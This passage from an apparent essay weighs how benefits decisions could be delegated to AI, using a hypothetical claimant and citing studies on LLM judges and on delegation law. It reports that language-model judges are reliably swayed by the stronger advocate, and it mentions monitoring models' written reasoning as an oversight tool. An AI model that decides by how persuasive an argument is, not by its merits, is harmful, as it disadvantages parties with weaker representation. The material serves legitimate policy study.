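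Ignoring sympathy is good only when the law makes sympathy irrelevant. The researchers also told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that the model should take it into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the strong effect of precedent disappeared. In Berg's case, the statute makes hardship relevant to the waiver. A system that dismissed her rent arrears as an appeal to pity would misapply the law, even if it did so consistently.

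A good judge also has to listen to arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 set-ups of language models as judges. They chose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which appeal judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly wrong. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. Each judge model then saw the facts and one argument per side, with the two arguments written by different models.

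Chance determined which advocate argued which side. If a judge model decided only on the merits, each advocate should therefore have won about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that result as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200 = 0.25, which is how far the stronger advocate's win rate exceeds one half.

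Every judge model was persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won on average between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The large commercial models were less easily swayed than many others, but they still favoured the strongest advocate in that match-up about 66% to 79% of the time.

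A low score can also reflect poor judgment, because a model that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, and decides by chance or by the order of the arguments, would look hard to persuade. In the match between the strongest and weakest advocates, a small model with minimal reasoning had the lowest score.

These results matter most where the two sides have unequal resources. Suppose an agency faces claimants in 1,000 evenly balanced disputes and has the better AI advocate. If that advocate wins 70% of them, the agency wins 700 cases instead of 500, although its legal position is no stronger. Human judges may also favour good advocates, and the models' win rates don't show whether people would be less swayed. The cases were also deliberately difficult, so the effect should be smaller where the law is clear.

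*Judge AI* and the persuadability study are compatible, because a defendant's remorse may have no effect on a model's decisions even if the quality of a lawyer's argument does. Together they support delegating decisions with clear rules and little argument, but not contested ones. They also show a risk in stepwise adoption, since a persuasive submission could influence the system's draft, and that fluent draft could then influence Keller. He should therefore read Berg's own account, not just the system's version of it.

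### Conditions for delegation

If lawmakers delegate decisions to AI, American administrative law offers some conditions for doing so. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies that law to the use of AI in governing AI, not to individual benefits cases. But the problem is similar, because a legislature also gives power to an agency that knows more than it does and may pursue different goals.

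Caputo draws lessons from how courts and Congress handle delegation to agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. The agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards. People affected by a proposed rule can comment before the agency adopts it. Courts can enforce these requirements even if they lack the expertise to judge whether the agency reached the best result.

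For Berg, the first lesson supports delegating the arithmetic, which follows a fixed formula, and reserving the waiver for an official. The classification could also be delegated if the legislature or the agency adopted a public rule that travel refunds never count as income. Software could then apply the rule to clearly labelled payments without Keller's approval, because humans would already have settled the legal question after hearing from the people affected.

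The requirement to give true reasons is harder to meet. Caputo suggests that studying the inner workings of AI models and monitoring their written reasoning could eventually give people more assurance than they get from human agencies. Human explanations are imperfect. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it appeared to influence their decisions. Keller's written reasons might also omit what persuaded him. Unlike an AI model, though, he can answer for the decision and use his legal power to change it if Berg shows him that he was wrong.

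### What each arrangement secures

An agency can combine several of these arrangements. It could get public approval for the system, let software do the arithmetic, ask Berg to check the payments, have Keller decide the contested steps, and still allow an appeal. The table assumes that each arrangement works as its supporters intend. "Contestability" means how easily the affected person can find and challenge an error.

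| Arrangement | Accuracy | Speed | Answerability | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise adoption | Good if officials have time and notice errors | Moderate | Strong: a named official answers for each step | Strong: the person can challenge each finding |
| Public approval of the system | Can keep bad systems out, but doesn't correct individual cases | Slow to start, then depends on the procedure | Strong for the agency's choice of system | Strong before adoption, weak in individual cases |
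| Separate tasks for AI and humans | Depends mainly on unaided human judgment | Moderate | Strong: the official's contribution is clear | Strong if the official gives reasons |
| Humans only on appeal | Depends on the system and on who appeals | Very fast at first | Weak until someone appeals | Available, but the affected person bears the burden |
| Parties check a summary, then a human signs off | Good for misunderstood claims, weaker for later reasoning | Fast if the parties respond | Moderate to strong, depending on the human's review | Strong for parties who can take part |
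| Full delegation to AI | Potentially high for clear rules, doubtful for contested cases | Very fast | Weak: an institution answers, but no person judged the case | Weak unless the law adds reasons and a human appeal |
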